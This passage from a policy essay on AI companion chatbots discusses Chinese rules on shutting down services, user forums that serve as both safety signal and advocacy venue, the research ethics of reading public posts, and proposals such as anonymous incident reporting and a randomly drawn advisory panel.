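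The final text also protects users less than the table might suggest. It sets no minimum notice period and no minimum time for saving records afterwards, so Doubao could allow three months and Qwen none under the same rules. The duty to give notice applies when a provider ends a service entirely, so it may not cover a model update that leaves the app running but makes the companion unrecognisable. Fines for most serious violations do not exceed 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), a negligible amount for ByteDance.

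Users who objected to the Chinese removals did not generally reject regulation. Those in Yuan and colleagues' study proposed stronger protection for minors, reminders about time spent, explanations of decisions, appeals, longer notice, complete exports and read-only access to old conversations. A regulator could have adopted most of these without weakening protections for children, and a hearing might have produced a similar list.

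### Can a forum be both sensor and stakeholder?

A developer that uses the same forum both to monitor users and to consult them may undermine both efforts. Monitoring works best when users behave as they would if nobody were watching, whereas consultation requires them to know that someone is listening, and they speak in order to influence the result.

Some members may not post about dependence or a frightening reply because they think it will lead to new restrictions, even though these are the posts a safety team most needs to see. On rednote, one user urged others to show restraint because attention from outsiders might threaten everyone's access, and a commenter opposed reporting a service to the authorities.

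Campaigns may lead some users to post more. One rednote user told people to keep withholding their support from a company because she believed it was monitoring the size of the reaction. Users also circulated complaint templates. This is ordinary, honest campaigning, but it distorts any count of complaints. Lai notes in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* that people write social media posts for an audience and may heighten their grief or anger for effect.

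Community members who want to keep a model have a reason to play down its harms while it is running, and to exaggerate the harm of losing it once the company announces its removal. Both distortions make keeping the model look safer than it is, so they do not cancel out. The evidence for both effects comes from a handful of posts, so their size is unknown.

### Consent to being read

Researchers usually do not need permission to study public posts. Rowe and colleagues note that university ethics boards generally do not require a full review for public, pseudonymous data without identifying details. They also acknowledge that posting publicly is not the same as agreeing to be studied. To reduce the risk to users, they paraphrased their examples so that the originals could not be found by searching, used a source that removes posts when users delete them, and published only summaries. They also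 chose a service that would not use the posts to train models.

These are sensible precautions against exposing individuals, but they don't address whether members mind being studied. Fiesler and Proferes (2018) surveyed Twitter users for *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* and found that few had known researchers could use their tweets. Most thought researchers should need consent, although their answers depended heavily on the type of study. Members of a companion forum, who risk harassment if identified, may well feel more strongly.

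Lee and colleagues worked with the communities. Three moderators reviewed their survey before it went out, and the researchers recruited members according to each forum's guidelines. They avoided calling participants "users" because the communities felt that the word belittled their relationships. Two interviewees chose to appear under their full names, evidently because getting credit for what they had said mattered more to them than the protection of anonymity.

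Researchers can ask moderators for permission, but moderators cannot consent on behalf of thousands of members, and one who wants to protect a product could keep researchers out. If every forum could refuse, those with the most to hide would be the most likely to do so. A reasonable compromise is to read fully public posts without permission when looking for serious harm, but to tell communities before starting regular monitoring. Where a forum admits only approved members, researchers should say who they are and ask for permission.

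A developer has more responsibility than a university does when it studies these communities. It may not need an ethics board's approval to read posts about its own product, and it may be able to use details in a pseudonymous post to identify the customer's account, which it can then change or close. China's measures require separate consent before a company trains a model on sensitive personal information from users' conversations with its service, but this requirement does not cover posts about the service on other sites. A developer that monitors forums should therefore promise publicly not to link posts to accounts, except when someone is in immediate danger.

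### Keeping the two roles apart

Aviation offers a way to reduce the fear of reporting. American pilots were reluctant to tell the Federal Aviation Administration about their mistakes because the agency could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead, removed the names and passed on the lessons. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. An independent body could do the same for AI companions, provided nobody lost access to a companion for reporting a problem with it.

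Developers could also separate the two roles by letting a single post open an investigation but never letting the number of posts decide the outcome. Campaigning would then draw attention to a problem without determining how serious it appeared. If someone reported that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm, staff would look for similar conversations in the logs. If hundreds of people wrote that a new model was cold, the company would ask a random sample of current and former users whether they agreed.

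Members would advise the developer through a separate panel. It might consist of 30 people, half drawn at random from adults who use the product as a companion, and the rest from former users, relatives and people whom a chatbot has harmed. The developer would consult the panel before any planned retirement or major change of personality, and publish the panel's advice with its own response. Panelists would serve for only a year, so that the panel did not become another small group of regulars. Thirty people are too few to measure opinion or detect a one in 1,000 risk, so the panel would have to see the safety data and hear from clinicians before giving advice.

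Neither arrangement would remove the incentive to post strategically, because some members would still believe that the company was counting posts. Researchers could measure how much this matters by recruiting a dozen forums whose moderators were willing to take part and surveying members confidentially every month about dependence and distress. They would tell members of half the forums, chosen at random, at the start that an independent group was monitoring posts for safety problems, and tell the rest three months later. If public posts about dependence fell in the first group while the confidential answers stayed the same, the announcement had probably silenced people. With only 12 forums, the study would detect only a large effect, but an effect of that size is what would make monitoring useless.
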